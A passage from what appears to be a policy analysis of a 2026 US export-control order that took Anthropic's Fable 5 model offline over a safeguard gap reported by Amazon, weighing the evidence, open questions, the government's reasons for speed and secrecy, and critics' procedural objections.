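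The government therefore seems to have had better evidence for lifting the order than it has shown for imposing it. The developer made a claim that supported lifting the order, and government testers examined it and sent it back at least once. A reviewer could copy that part of the process with little change.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong." If CAISI thought so highly of the old safeguards, the worldwide shutdown is harder to justify, but we have only Anthropic's summary of the researchers' opinion. Lutnick referred only to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, and Fox Business reported that it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

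The assurances may have mattered as much as the repair. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about flaws, and computing power for government research. Most of these promises have nothing to do with whether Fable 5 was safe to restore, though they may be good policies. A company whose main product is offline is in a weak position to refuse such requests, even if nobody makes them a formal condition.

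### What the public record leaves open

On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Two of the signers, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, backed the FRONTIER Act a month later. Kessler's testimony answers part of the letter, but the public record still doesn't answer these questions:

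- What tests supported the finding of unacceptable risk, who ran them, and when?
- What military intelligence use did the department have in mind?
- Did the department test other companies' models against the same standard?
- What criteria did it use to decide that the restriction could end?

It is also unclear whether a group linked to China ever had access to Mythos, or whether the other companies that called officials had done their own tests. Without those answers, an outsider can't say whether the order was a mistake. There is good public evidence that Fable 5's safeguards had a gap, but only weak public evidence that the gap was dangerous. The classified evidence could be stronger.

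### The case for speed and secrecy

The government had good reasons to move quickly. Anthropic had described the underlying model as exceptionally dangerous and said Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. If Amazon's researchers could get past the safeguards within days of launch, hostile hackers might have done so too. Officials also tried persuasion first, and one called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us," according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The models ran on Anthropic's servers, so the government could reverse a mistaken order and could reasonably act on less evidence than a permanent ban would require.

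Secrecy can also be justified, because a private letter to one company avoids two risks. A public explanation of the flaw might have taught attackers how to use it before Anthropic repaired it, and details of suspected Chinese access might have revealed how US intelligence agencies learned of that access.

These arguments justify the first evening of the order much better than they justify the next 18 days. They also support keeping the evidence from the public, but not from Anthropic, which had already seen Amazon's report and needed to know what to repair. If some of the evidence was too sensitive to show Anthropic, a judge could have examined it in private, as the First Circuit suggested for the tapes and interview records in *Acevedo-Ramos*.

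### The critics' case

Many security specialists thought the government had misjudged the flaw. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, and that models need to be able to do this kind of work to help defenders. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Moussouris's opinion is more useful evidence than the letter because she had read the report, and it isn't clear how many of the signers had.

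Others objected to the procedure. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, argues that the June 12 letter imposed the mandatory advance approval that President Trump's executive order had disclaimed ten days earlier, "with even less process than the voluntary framework it replaced." A Cato analysis argues that the government should treat like cases alike, and that other companies also offer models with advanced hacking abilities. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. That answers Cato's objection if the bypass released abilities unique to Mythos, but not if Anthropic is right that many weaker models could do the same work.

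The order's lack of written reasons was more damaging because critics suspected political motives. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court for designating it a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes. Written findings would have given a court or a congressional committee something to test that denial against.

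The shutdown also hurt people outside the dispute. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) quotes a British member of parliament who said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5. Nolan also reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models.

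Murphy's concern applies to developers' admissions. Anthropic's public statements that its model was dangerous and its safeguards imperfect made the order easier to defend. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. That threat may lead more companies to submit models for testing before launch. But a company that has watched Anthropic's experience may submit its next model on time and describe the model's dangers much more cautiously.
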